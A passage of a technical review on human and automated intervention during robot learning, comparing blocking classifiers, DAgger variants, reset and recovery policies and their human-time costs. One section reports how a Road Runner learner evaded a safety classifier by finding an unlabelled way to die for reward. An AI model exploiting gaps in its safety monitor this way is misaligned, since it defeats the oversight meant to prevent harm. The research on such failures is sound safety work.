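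That signal should compare the proposal with the correction instead of penalizing every takeover equally. If a late correction matches what the learner was already proposing, HACO's preference term is zero and PVP's labels of +1 and −1 pull equally in opposite directions, so neither strongly punishes a good action. If an automatic safeguard stays on permanently, crediting the proposal is reasonable, since the learner will never have to act without the safeguard.

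Storing both actions does not correct errors in the operator's judgement. If the operator repeatedly stops a harmless movement, the learner will come to avoid it, and the data will contain no example of it turning out well. To reveal this over-caution, the robot has to act without help in situations where a mistake would do little damage.

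## Predicting when a takeover is needed

The record of which actions a person blocked can also be used to train a program to recognise danger. Some of these programs block actions themselves, so the person can leave. Others call the person, who then makes the correction. In both cases, safety depends on how often the program misses a danger.

### A classifier that learns to block

Saunders and colleagues automated the blocking in their Atari experiments in three steps:

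1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched a new learner play a slowed-down game. The person replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one, and the learner received a penalty for proposing it. The program recorded every state and proposed action, and whether the person had blocked it.
2. With the game paused, the researchers trained an image classifier to predict which actions the person would block.
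3. The classifier did the blocking for the next 12 to 24 hours of training, with the game at full speed and nobody overseeing it.

The classifier gives each action a score between 0 and 1, and the program blocks actions that score above a threshold. Because a missed catastrophe is much worse than a needless block, Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the learner can make progress.

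| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 with no oversight |

In Road Runner, the learner died once every 10,000 frames instead of once every 200. With no oversight, the learner had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

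The classifier has to stay on permanently. Even after mastering Pong, the learner tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off further learning and made the policy always choose its most probable action. They attribute the attempts to forgetting. Once the learner avoids the zone, nothing in its new data teaches it to keep doing so, and further training gradually erases what it learned. The classifier doesn't forget because its training has ended.

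In Pong, the same classifier protected other learners, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. But the paddle's height is easy to recognise, and more varied dangers were harder to recognise.

### How a learner got past the classifier

An early version of the Road Runner classifier kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.

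The player in this game runs from a coyote. Dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of the first level, where a half-trained learner can earn more points than on the second. The classifier blocked the usual way of dying at that moment, but the learner found another, which was to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. The classifier probably missed this because the position looks different from the others in the game.

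This failure could have happened even if the classifier had matched the person's recorded decisions with high accuracy. As the learner changes, it reaches positions that the person never labelled. It also gains from the classifier's mistakes, because it receives a penalty when the classifier blocks a death and points when the classifier misses one. Even if the classifier misses very few ways of dying, the learner can find one of them by trial and error and then repeat it.

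Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the classifier's 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They also suggest bringing the person back to label more data as the learner's behaviour changes. To do this, someone has to notice that the classifier no longer works, and on a real robot the first sign could be an accident.

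### The labour needed to label rare catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time as

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

where t_human is the time needed to judge one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each such example. In Pong, t_human was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120:

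0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

A new learner supplies examples quickly because it often attempts catastrophic actions. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the learner had avoided them that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days of uninterrupted watching. Training a classifier that can replace the person therefore takes more of the person's time when the learner is safer.

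Dangers that occur only late in a task also lengthen the time a human must oversee training. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player can die by walking off a ledge, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing this training would take at least a year.

In a 2018 summary of the work, Saunders and colleagues compare four hours of labelling in Space Invaders with the 125 hours they say a person would have needed to oversee all 5 million frames of training. The 125-hour figure seems too low, because they labelled about 40,000 frames in those four hours, and at that rate of 10,000 an hour, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The classifier may have saved more time than they claimed, unless the two frame counts use different units.

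Letting the person rest while the learner is far from danger would reduce the labour. Saunders and colleagues point out that a program deciding when to call the person back must then have no false negatives. It must either block every new kind of catastrophe itself or make sure the person is watching when one arises. In some tasks, the program could block any action that might lead somewhere unfamiliar and leave it for the person to judge later, so nobody would have to be ready at all times.

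### Checking several steps ahead

A classifier that judges one action at a time can prevent only accidents that are still avoidable just before they happen. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to accidents that the learner has to avoid earlier.

The program learns to predict the state that follows each action. Before the robot moves, the program simulates several steps of the current policy and uses a classifier to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in each simulated state. If any estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner chooses a different action.

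In two of the five simulated tasks, a puck with a top speed of 0.025 units per step must reach a target without entering a forbidden area. In one task, the puck can lose all of that speed in a single step, so a warning one step ahead can keep it out of the forbidden area. In the other, the puck can lose only 0.002 per step. At top speed it needs 13 steps and about 0.16 units of distance to stop, so a warning one step ahead comes too late.

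The results fit this explanation. The one-step method of Saunders and colleagues, adapted to continuous movement, protected the puck that had strong brakes but was unreliable in the other four tasks. Looking ahead almost eliminated catastrophes for both pucks. It also reduced, but did not eliminate, catastrophes for a robot arm avoiding a bar and for a four-legged robot avoiding walls or an obstacle.

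A person oversaw training for about three hours with the pucks and the arm, and five with the four-legged robot. To collect dangerous examples faster, Xu and colleagues hid the penalty for hitting the obstacle from the learner and started some attempts right next to the obstacle. They labelled only the obstacle as unsafe. On a real robot, collecting such examples would cause collisions unless the person stopped each movement just before contact and labelled it then.

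After the oversight period, a missed alarm leads to a collision because nobody is there to prevent it. Looking ahead adds a source of missed alarms, because the program may wrongly predict that the robot will stop in time. Xu and colleagues say that the program has to simulate enough steps for the task, which requires some knowledge of the task beforehand.

### Robots that ask for help

If a program can recognise danger but can't correct it, the robot can call a person. Researchers call this approach robot-gated, as opposed to human-gated. Most of the work on it comes from imitation learning, and the methods differ mainly in what triggers the call.

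*Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, an early method for predicting when a takeover is needed. A classifier uses the camera image to predict whether the learner's steering differs too much from an expert's. If it does, the expert drives. Steering runs from −1 to 1, and the limit on the squared difference was 0.0025, so a predicted difference above 0.05 triggered a takeover.

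In a racing simulator, a car trained only on recorded driving completed its laps with this protection. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on an empty track and 10.81% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the car could drive without help.

The expert, however, was a program that knew the exact position of every car and could take over instantly, which a person can't do. Zhang and Cho also trained a classifier to predict a deviation one second ahead and saw a similar trend, but drivers of real cars took 1.14 seconds on average to respond. A person who looks away until the alarm sounds could therefore respond too late even when the prediction is correct, and if the alarm never sounds, the car may leave the road.

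Disagreement with the expert is also an imperfect measure of danger. Ten centimetres above a socket, a plug can be 5 mm off course without doing any harm, but at the socket the same error can bend the pins. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a measure of how familiar the robot's situation is. They train several networks to do the same task and let the robot act only if both of these conditions hold:

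- discrepancy: ‖a_robot − a_expert‖² ≤ τ
- doubt: the variance of the networks' proposed actions ≤ χ

Here a_robot is the average of the networks' outputs. Suppose five networks output moves of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 mm to the right for a plug. The variance is 0.02 mm². If the plug is somewhere the training data don't cover, the outputs might be −2, −1, 0.5, 2 and 3 mm, with a variance of 3.4 mm². The outputs are similar where the networks have learned from the same examples and tend to differ elsewhere.

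Menda and colleagues compared the discrepancy rule with the doubt rule on a simulated pendulum. The discrepancy rule let the robot act in scattered states where it happened to agree with the expert, which were often dangerous. The doubt rule kept the robot near familiar states. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule also produced better learners for the same loss of performance during training. Both experiments used programs as experts.

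Under the full rule, a person has to keep watching, because the program must compare against the expert's action whenever doubt is low. With the doubt rule alone, the person could look away, but that rule misses dangers in familiar places. For example, a robot that has inserted a plug a hundred times may still be one millimetre from bending a pin. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this problem at bottlenecks, where even an expert has to pass close to danger.

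They also offer no method for choosing the thresholds. *CubeDAgger* (2025) explains that this is difficult because nobody knows before training how much the networks will disagree. Its method adds a constraint that keeps their disagreement below a specified threshold during training. This makes the threshold more meaningful, but a constraint on familiar data can't ensure that the networks will disagree when the robot encounters a new danger.

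### Fewer and longer takeovers

A single threshold can make control switch back and forth between the robot and the operator. If the robot calls for help when its predicted error exceeds 0.05 and takes control back as soon as the prediction falls to 0.049, the operator may have to take over again a moment later.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, used a lower threshold for handing control back than for requesting help. During a takeover, the program also knows what the person is doing, so it can measure the difference from the robot's proposal instead of predicting it. They calculate the burden on the person as

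B = L·C + D

where C is the number of switches in either direction, L is the time each one takes and D is the time spent in control. Suppose each switch takes as long as ten robot actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost 10 × 20 + 20 = 220 time units. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost 10 × 4 + 20 = 60, although the person controls the robot for just as long.

This seems to conflict with the HACO experiments, in which the car learned more from frequent short takeovers than from rare long ones. To make long takeovers more informative, LazyDAgger adds small random disturbances to the person's commands, so that the person also demonstrates how to recover from them. Such disturbances are easier to accept in fabric smoothing than in driving.

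LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger on average in three simulated movement tasks. With a real robot handling fabric, it again needed 60% fewer switches, and its success rate was 60% higher.

Hoque and colleagues assume that the robot can pause while it waits for the person. A robot arm can usually stop above a socket, but a car in traffic can't stop safely just anywhere, and a glass slipping from a gripper will keep slipping even if the arm stops. When pausing is safe, a slow response only delays the robot, so the person can do other work between requests.

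### Novelty, risk and a takeover budget

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, addressed the problem of familiar but difficult places by using two scores. Novelty is the disagreement among five policy networks, as in EnsembleDAgger. Risk comes from a critic that estimates the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task:

Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q_goal(s, a)

The training target for Q_goal is 1 once the robot has reached the goal and γ·Q_goal(s′, a′) otherwise, with γ = 0.9999. If the critic estimates a 30% chance of success when a ring is wedged against the side of a peg, the risk is 0.7, even if the robot has often seen a wedged ring.

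The robot requests help if either score exceeds its threshold. It takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is low.

The operator sets these thresholds indirectly by choosing α, the share of steps at which the robot may request help. With α = 1%, the program sets each threshold so that 1% of all the states the robot has visited score above it, or 50 states out of 5,000. Control returns to the robot only when the risk is below the median for all visited states. The program recalculates the thresholds after every episode.

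Because either the novelty score or the risk score can trigger a request, the total number of requests can exceed the budget. In a simulated task where a robot threads a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%.

The budget also doesn't limit how long each takeover lasts. The table covers 10,000 training steps per method on the ring task. The human control rates are calculated from the reported action counts and exclude the initial demonstrations.

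| Method | Takeovers | Human control rate | Failed training attempts | Success without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 15% | 25 of 73 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 10% | 30 of 67 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (person decides) | 124 | 17% | 0 of 83 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 42% | 10 of 86 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy with about a third fewer takeovers than HG-DAgger, but the person controlled the robot for more than twice as long. With a budget of 1%, the human control rate was 42%. The longer takeovers gave ThriftyDAgger about 2,400 more human actions to learn from, which may explain part of its higher success rate.

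Both scores seem to matter, since removing either one cut success to 49%. On a second simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger did about as well as HG-DAgger, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 56%. With ThriftyDAgger, the operator again took over less often but controlled the robot for longer in total.

When a person watched throughout, every attempt on the ring task succeeded. When the robot decided when to request help, 12% of attempts failed with ThriftyDAgger and 45% with LazyDAgger. A failure here meant only that the robot ran out of time after 175 actions, so if it didn't request help when it needed to, the only consequence was one failed attempt.

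Hoque and colleagues also trained a real surgical robot to route a cable around four pegs. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 tests without help and HG-DAgger in 10, too small a difference to show which is better. A separate rule kept the robot at least 1 cm from the centre of each peg, whoever was in control. A missed request could therefore leave the cable in the wrong place, but the robot would not hit a peg.

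### One operator for three robots

The strongest evidence that requests for help can reduce monitoring time comes from the ThriftyDAgger user study. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help at once, the robots waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants had no card game and watched all three robots throughout.

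| Method | Takeovers | Time controlling a robot | Length of session | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 s | 793 s | 5.1 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 s | 613 s | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 s | 610 s | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 s | 626 s | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 58% of the session controlling a robot and could do something else for the rest, whereas HG-DAgger required their attention throughout. The robots completed 80% more tasks with ThriftyDAgger than with either of the next best methods. The HG-DAgger sessions were longer partly because the computer had to display all three robots at once, so comparing shares of session time is fairer than comparing seconds.

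Participants found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more frustrating and mentally demanding than the other two. Keeping track of three robots at once was hard, and SafeDAgger kept interrupting the card game, often for situations that seemed very similar.

An operator could not have supervised many more robots this way. Each robot took up about 19% of the operator's time, so five would have needed nearly all of it. Robots in the study already had to wait for help, for an average of 26 steps with ThriftyDAgger. Waiting was harmless in the simulation, but if a robot can't pause safely, an operator must be free whenever it needs help.

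### Setting a threshold by missed dangers

A takeover budget controls how often the robot requests help, but the robot can still miss dangerous states. Suppose 250 of the 5,000 earlier states would have led to damage without help. A risk-score threshold that flags only the 50 riskiest states would miss at least 200 of those 250, even if the score ranked every state perfectly.

Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering the budget at night, when fewer operators are available. This would raise the thresholds, so the robot would continue in situations where it would request help during the day. If those situations could cause damage, slowing or stopping the robot until morning would be safer.

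An alternative, called conformal prediction, sets the threshold using known dangers. Suppose a person has labelled 120 dangerous states, as in Pong, and the program sets the threshold at the lowest warning score among them. If the next danger comes from the same source as these examples, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 121. The chance that it scores below all the others, and so is missed, is at most 1/121, or 0.8%. Setting the threshold at the sixth-lowest score would allow misses of up to 5%. These limits hold even with a poor warning score, although the robot will then request help far too often.

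The limit applies to each danger, so misses can still add up over a long training run. It also depends on the examples being independent. If the 120 states come from only ten incidents, they provide much less evidence than states from 120 separate incidents. A learner that keeps changing will also meet dangers unlike the earlier examples, as happened in Road Runner.

Setting a limit on novelty is a particular concern in reinforcement learning because a robot like HIL-SERL's deliberately tries new movements, whereas the robots in the DAgger experiments copied an expert. With a strict limit, the robot would constantly call the operator, and with a loose one it would explore without supervision.

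HIL-SERL's critic already estimates future success, so it could also supply a risk score. But the policy learns to choose actions that this critic values highly, including any it overvalues, and the gate would treat those actions as safe too. A separate critic that the policy doesn't use to choose its actions would not automatically share these mistakes. It could still fail if the task reward favours a dangerous shortcut, as Saunders and colleagues' classifier did despite being separate from the learner.

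## Automated recovery and resets in place of human takeovers

An operator who takes over stops the bad action and also frees the jammed plug, reopens the gripper after a failed grasp, or puts the block back where it started. To replace the operator, a system needs a rule for when to step in, a controller that can carry out the recovery, and a rule for handing control back to the learner.

### Learning to undo the task

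*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained two policies that take turns. A forward policy attempts the task, then a reset policy tries to return everything to the starting position. The reset policy has its own reward, which is high in states that resemble the start, such as standing upright for a walking robot.

The reset policy's critic also acts as a gate. Before the robot carries out an action a that the forward policy proposes, the program checks whether

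Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If a successful reset gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability that the robot can still get back to the start. Suppose a robot is pushing a block near the edge of a table, and the threshold Q_min is 0.4. A push towards the middle has a value of 0.9, so it goes ahead. A push towards the edge has a value of 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the reset policy takes control and brings the block back for the next attempt. A person resets the scene only after the reset policy has failed a set number of times.

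In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% with little effect on the number of steps the learner needed. On a simulated pushing task, the method learned somewhat more slowly than ordinary training but reached the same reward with half the manual resets. A simulated running robot next to a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest the reward was higher because the robot spent less time stuck in places it couldn't leave.

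The critic has to learn which states are irreversible, so early in training it can still let the robot enter one. Training several critics and stopping the robot whenever any of them gives a low value is more cautious, but it may also prevent useful exploration.

An action can also cause damage without preventing a reset. A robot that dents a socket and then withdraws can start again, so the reset critic has no basis for blocking the action that caused the dent.

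### Predicting failures and steering away

Recovery RL, the method with separate task and recovery policies described earlier, looks for danger directly. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, give the training target for its risk critic, where c is 1 if a step violates a safety constraint and 0 otherwise:

c + (1 − c)·γ·Q_risk(s′, a′)

If a violation is certain to occur in k steps, the risk is γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the recovery policy would take over six steps before the violation, when the risk is 0.53, but not seven steps before, when it is 0.48. If the violation had a probability of only 50%, the risk would stay below the threshold beforehand, and the recovery policy would not take over in advance. The discount factor and the threshold therefore determine how early recovery starts and which risks the robot takes.

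Li, Lei and colleagues replaced this critic with a world model, a network that predicts the results of an action. Their method, FARL, predicts several steps ahead, as Xu and colleagues' program did, but switches control to a recovery policy if the predicted failures add up to more than a threshold. The learner regains control as soon as an action it proposes passes the same check. The world model and the recovery policy are trained on recordings beforehand and stay fixed while the robot trains.

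An operator spent 30 to 60 minutes per task making these recordings, which showed the task, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. The operator deliberately steered the robot into the failures. In one task, the researchers only assumed that the object was fragile. With a truly fragile object, collecting the data could cause some of the damage the system is meant to prevent.

On a real robot arm, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures over 50 training episodes than the same kind of learner without protection. The three tasks were pushing an object around a wall, pushing one past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball without letting it leave the playing area. Each failed step counts as a separate failure, so one long contact with the wall counts many times.

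In simulation, FARL reduced failed episodes by 43.6% on average. Replacing the world model with Recovery RL's critic caused 14% to 92% more failed episodes, depending on the task. Even with the world model, the simulated robots had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes per million steps.

Li, Lei and colleagues also report an 11.3% performance gain on the real robot, which matches FARL's average improvement over its own starting policy. The unprotected learner started from a lower score and improved by 15% on average, so the experiment doesn't show that preventing failures made learning faster. Scores also varied too much to show that it made learning slower.

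### Guidance from one demonstration

FARL intervenes to prevent failures, but operators also take over when a robot is harmlessly wasting time. Liu and colleagues found that people intervened during HIL-SERL training when the robot hovered around one position, moved away from the target because of errors in the critic, or got stuck on an obstacle. Their system, AutoSERL, handles these cases with geometric rules and a single demonstration.

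Before training, someone marks two positions on the demonstration, one that is safe to return to and one where the robot has stable contact with the target object. As an attempt proceeds, a window slides along the demonstration. If the tool is more than 2 cm from every point in the window, a motion planner moves it towards the nearest one, and the learner regains control once the tool is within 5 mm of that point. The program skips the correction if the point lies behind the robot, to avoid undoing progress.

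Another rule detects when the robot is stuck. The program finds the point on the demonstration closest to the tool and compares it with the point that was closest 20 steps earlier. If the two are less than 5 mm apart and the robot is between the marked points, the planner moves the robot back to the safe position. The program then replays the recorded movement up to the point of contact.

Once the robot succeeds with fewer than ten interventions in an attempt, the program turns off all guidance for the rest of training. When the researchers left the guidance on, performance on a drawer-opening task peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined, partly because the robot came to rely on the corrections. When the program used the sliding window but had no recovery for a stuck robot, the robot did worse than with no help at all, because the window could lead it into places where it got stuck.

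AutoSERL succeeded in 50 of 50 tests on all six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL was two minutes faster at inserting a USB plug, equally fast on two tasks, and slower on three tasks that involved hanging an object on a hook. Learning to hang a spoon, for example, took AutoSERL 35 minutes and HIL-SERL 70.

These tests favoured replaying a demonstration because the starting position and target were fixed. The researchers also labelled the rewards by hand, so training still required human work even though the corrections were automated.

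### Acting on stalled progress

A single demonstration contains little information about how to recover from a badly folded towel. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead learned recovery from many earlier attempts. It intervenes when progress stalls, much as the operators in the Q-OIL study did.

A network trained beforehand estimates progress V, which runs from 0 at the start of a successful attempt to 1 at the end. The program compares the last eight changes in V with an expected gain of 0.005 per step:

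R_t = (1 − V_t)·Σ 0.9^i·(0.005 − ΔV_{t−i}), for i from 0 to 7

If V is 0.3 and hasn't changed for eight steps, R is about 0.02. If V has instead been rising by 0.01 per step, R is about −0.02. Another network predicts R, and recovery starts when the prediction is zero or higher. Deng and colleagues include the factor 1 − V to reduce the risk score near the end of the task. But as written, the factor can't change the sign of R, so it doesn't affect the decision at this threshold.

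To recover, the program searches a memory of earlier attempts for the situation most like the current one. It takes a later, higher-value state from that attempt as its goal. A recovery policy then produces eight movements towards the goal. The program checks progress again and, if progress has resumed, lets the learner continue. The operator can still take over if the robot reaches an unsafe or unfamiliar state.

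In Deng and colleagues' tests on five real tasks, the human control rate was 14.6%, compared with 34.3% for HIL-SERL. The success rate was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL, a difference of seven attempts out of 100. A version of FARL had a human control rate of 24.6% and a success rate of 77%, but they had replaced FARL's world model with an image classifier, so this is not a direct test of the original method.

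Recognising that the robot needed help solved only part of the problem. When the researchers removed the retrieved goals, the program detected stalled progress just as accurately on recorded data, but success on two tasks fell from 95% to 85% and human control rose from 11.1% to 16.1%.

### Choosing among three controllers

UniIntervene's recovery policy stays the same throughout training, while the learner's need for help changes. In UniIntervene++, Lin and colleagues added a scheduler that learns during training which of three controllers to use:

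- the learner policy
- trajectory correction, which steers the robot towards a reachable point on a successful demonstration
- CodePolicy, a task-specific program that combines movements, gripper commands and pauses, using estimates of where the objects are

The chosen controller runs until it finishes or reaches its step limit, the attempt ends, or a safety override interrupts it. The scheduler then chooses again. It can select trajectory correction only if there is a suitable point to aim for, and CodePolicy only if there is a feasible plan.

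The scheduler has its own critic and its own reward. For a controller that runs for k steps, the reward is

Σ γ^j·r_{t+j} − c_call − c_dur·min(k/K, 1)

The sum is the task reward earned during those k steps. The call cost, c_call, is zero for the learner and has separate values for trajectory correction and CodePolicy. The last term is a penalty that grows with the length of the run, up to a limit, under all three controllers. The critic's target adds γ^k times the estimated value of the next choice.

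Suppose the expected result is worth 0.2 if the learner continues and 0.6 if CodePolicy takes over, and calling CodePolicy carries a penalty of 0.05. With the duration penalty left out, the scheduler compares 0.55 with 0.2 and chooses CodePolicy. Once the learner's value reaches 0.58, the scheduler chooses the learner, even though CodePolicy would still do slightly better without the call penalty. A higher call penalty therefore returns control to the learner sooner.

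The learner is the same as in HIL-SERL. Steps from trajectory correction and CodePolicy go into the demonstration buffer, as human corrections do, so the learner can train on them without being explicitly trained to imitate them.

### Testing the learner without help

A scheduler that keeps choosing a reliable program gets no evidence that the learner has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore set aside periods, called probes, in which only the learner may act. During each probe, the program measures the robot's progress along a demonstration path. The learner passes if

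- its progress is at least η times the demonstration's progress over the same number of steps
- it never strays further from the path than a set limit

If the demonstration covers 10 cm in that time and η is 0.8, the robot must advance at least 8 cm along the path to pass. Sideways movement doesn't count. The robot also passes if it completes the task.

The probes become longer after several passes in a row and shorter if the robot leaves the path or triggers a safety stop. A probe's result doesn't add to the scheduler's reward, but the scheduler still learns from what happened while the learner was in control.

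This test is stricter than necessary, because a learner that finds an equally good route could fail it by leaving the demonstrated path. The test also takes help away from a robot whose ability is still uncertain, so someone or something must be ready to stop the robot. Lin and colleagues did not test the system without probes, so the probes' separate effect is unknown.

### Results on five tasks

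Lin and colleagues compared the four methods on the same robot arm. Each cell gives the success rate after training, then the human control rate during training, both in per cent.

| Task | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | UniIntervene | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a ring | 83.33 / 39.15 | 53.33 / 17.07 | 85.00 / 25.32 | 88.33 / 0.30 |
| Inserting a tube | 85.00 / 39.65 | 80.00 / 0.10 | 73.33 / 15.80 | 91.67 / 2.58 |
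| Inserting a USB plug | 90.00 / 51.68 | 88.33 / 3.91 | 90.00 / 9.90 | 96.67 / 0.96 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85.00 / 63.11 | 80.00 / 16.80 | 90.00 / 10.90 | 86.67 / 0.01 |
| Folding a towel | 75.00 / 76.57 | 66.67 / 33.55 | 80.00 / 32.30 | 85.00 / 0.00 |
| Average | 83.67 / 54.03 | 73.67 / 14.29 | 83.67 / 18.84 | 89.67 / 0.77 |

On the USB task, UniIntervene++ trained for 18,000 steps, or 29 minutes, and the operator controlled the robot for about 17 seconds of that time. At HIL-SERL's intervention rate, a run of the same length would require about 15 minutes of human control.

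The difference in final success is less certain. Each success rate comes from 60 test attempts, so a gap of 3.33 percentage points is a difference of two attempts. These repeated tests took place after training, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers trained each method again.

AutoSERL was also at a disadvantage on some tasks because Liu and colleagues designed it for a robot already holding an object. Moving a ring, for example, requires the robot to grasp it first. In one attempt, the gripper closed without grasping anything, and AutoSERL guided it along the demonstrated path empty. UniIntervene++ reopened the gripper and tried again. On tube insertion, which suits AutoSERL better, it needed even less human control than UniIntervene++ but had a lower success rate.

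### The assistance behind the 0.77%

With UniIntervene++, automatic controllers or a person controlled 56.04% of training steps on average. The learner controlled about 44%, compared with about 46% under HIL-SERL. The automatic controllers therefore replaced the operator without reducing total assistance.

The learner became more independent during training. On the ring task, its share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51%, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88.33%.

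Much of the improvement depended on CodePolicy. The table shows success rates after the same training time. The version called SERL received no human corrections.

| Version | Moving a ring | Folding a towel |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, with no assistance | 0% | 0% |
| Without CodePolicy | 0% | 0% |
| Without trajectory correction | 50% | 47% |
| All three controllers, chosen at random with fixed probabilities | 75% | 80% |
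| UniIntervene++ | 88.33% | 85% |

Without CodePolicy, the robot rarely or never succeeded during training, so it had almost no rewards to learn from. Choosing controllers at random worked fairly well as long as CodePolicy was among them. The scheduler's learned choices added 13 percentage points on one task and 5 on the other.

CodePolicy needs a program suited to the task and a way to locate the objects, and the 0.77% doesn't include the work of preparing either. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often CodePolicy succeeds by itself. The learner's 85% would be more impressive if CodePolicy often failed, but if CodePolicy could already fold the towel reliably, the main benefit of training would be a policy that no longer needs the program.

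The 0.77% also excludes the time someone had to spend watching, ready to use the safety override. Lin and colleagues say that human takeovers occurred mainly early in training, when the learner could enter unsafe states, but they did not count training violations, so we can't tell from the results whether the robot had fewer collisions than under HIL-SERL. *Physical AI* notes that fewer interventions are not necessarily an improvement if failures increase.

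Other results suggest that automatic recovery isn't yet reliable enough to leave unattended. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a program was 71–83% accurate in deciding when to intervene. When it correctly detected a failure, its repair worked 70–77% of the time. By the paper's calculation, three attempts would fix 97.3–98.8% of these failures, but this assumes the attempts are independent. If a repair fails because a part has jammed, the next attempt may fail for the same reason.

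A system can also limit human help to failures it hasn't learned to handle. *Recova* (2026) does this by adding human demonstrations of new recoveries to its training data. Over four rounds of data collection on one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% to 0%. The robot learned by imitation, so it didn't have to try new actions as a reinforcement learner does.

### Different figures for HIL-SERL

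Luo and colleagues reported that human control eventually fell to 0% with HIL-SERL, while Lin and colleagues reported 54.03%. Most of the difference probably comes from how they measured it. Luo and colleagues averaged the rate over twenty episodes at a time, which shows how much help the robot still needed at each stage, while Lin and colleagues gave the share of steps under human control over the whole training run. If the operator's share falls steadily from 100% to 0%, it averages 50% over the whole run.

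Papers also calculate recent rates differently. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid* (2026) pools all the steps from the last five episodes, so long episodes count for more than they do in Luo and colleagues' average.

The whole-run intervention rate also depends on how long training lasts. In Luo and colleagues' USB experiment, the robot moved for 83 minutes, compared with 29 minutes for UniIntervene++. If an operator made 15 minutes of corrections early on and none afterwards, those corrections would take up 52% of a 29-minute run but 18% of an 83-minute run.

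These explanations don't account for the 34.3% that Deng and colleagues found for HIL-SERL, because their study also measured whole runs on the same type of robot arm. The two comparisons share three tasks, on which HIL-SERL's human control rate averaged 37% in the earlier paper and 60% in the later one. For wiping a whiteboard, the rates were 30.5% and 63.11%.

However, UniIntervene's rates for the tube and whiteboard tasks are the same in both papers. Lin and colleagues don't explain the change, but they may have reused those measurements and run HIL-SERL again, perhaps with an operator who took over more readily. The rate of 0.77% is still about 98% below the lower figure of 34.3%.

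### Practising without restoring the scene

Leave No Trace reduced manual resets by training a reset policy. But Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Find Something You Can't Do* that restoring an arbitrary scene can be harder than the original task. Their system, FIND, starts the next attempt from wherever the last one left the objects.

The robot practises eight tasks in four pairs that undo each other, such as putting a cube in a bowl and taking it out. A vision-language model looks at the scene and rules out tasks that aren't possible. The program then chooses among the rest, giving each task a weight of

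max(ε, 1 − p)

where p is its success rate over the last 20 attempts and ε is a small minimum weight. Suppose the robot can either take the cube out, which succeeds 90% of the time, or open a drawer, which succeeds 50% of the time. The weights are 0.1 and 0.5, so it practises opening the drawer 83% of the time. After each attempt, the model compares images from before and after to decide whether the robot succeeded, so nobody has to label the outcome.

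FIND uses residual learning to adjust the actions of a pretrained policy, and the robot carries out an adjusted action only if the critic rates it sufficiently higher than the original. This prevents poor adjustments from making the robot worse at its task, but the critic estimates task success, not the risk of damage.

Averaged over five training runs, success rose from 55% to 71.9%. Fang and colleagues describe the human work in one of these runs. In six hours and 456 attempts, a person had to restore the scene 30 times:

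- 21 times because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position
- seven times because objects were difficult to separate
- twice because an object was out of reach

That is once every 12 minutes on average, and the longest period without help was 48 minutes. A robot can usually wait safely when an object is out of reach, so a person could do other work until it needs them. This would save monitoring time as well as resets, as long as nothing dangerous can happen while the person is away. FIND's figures don't show whether that is the case, because they count only the times a person had to restore the scene before training could continue, not collisions.

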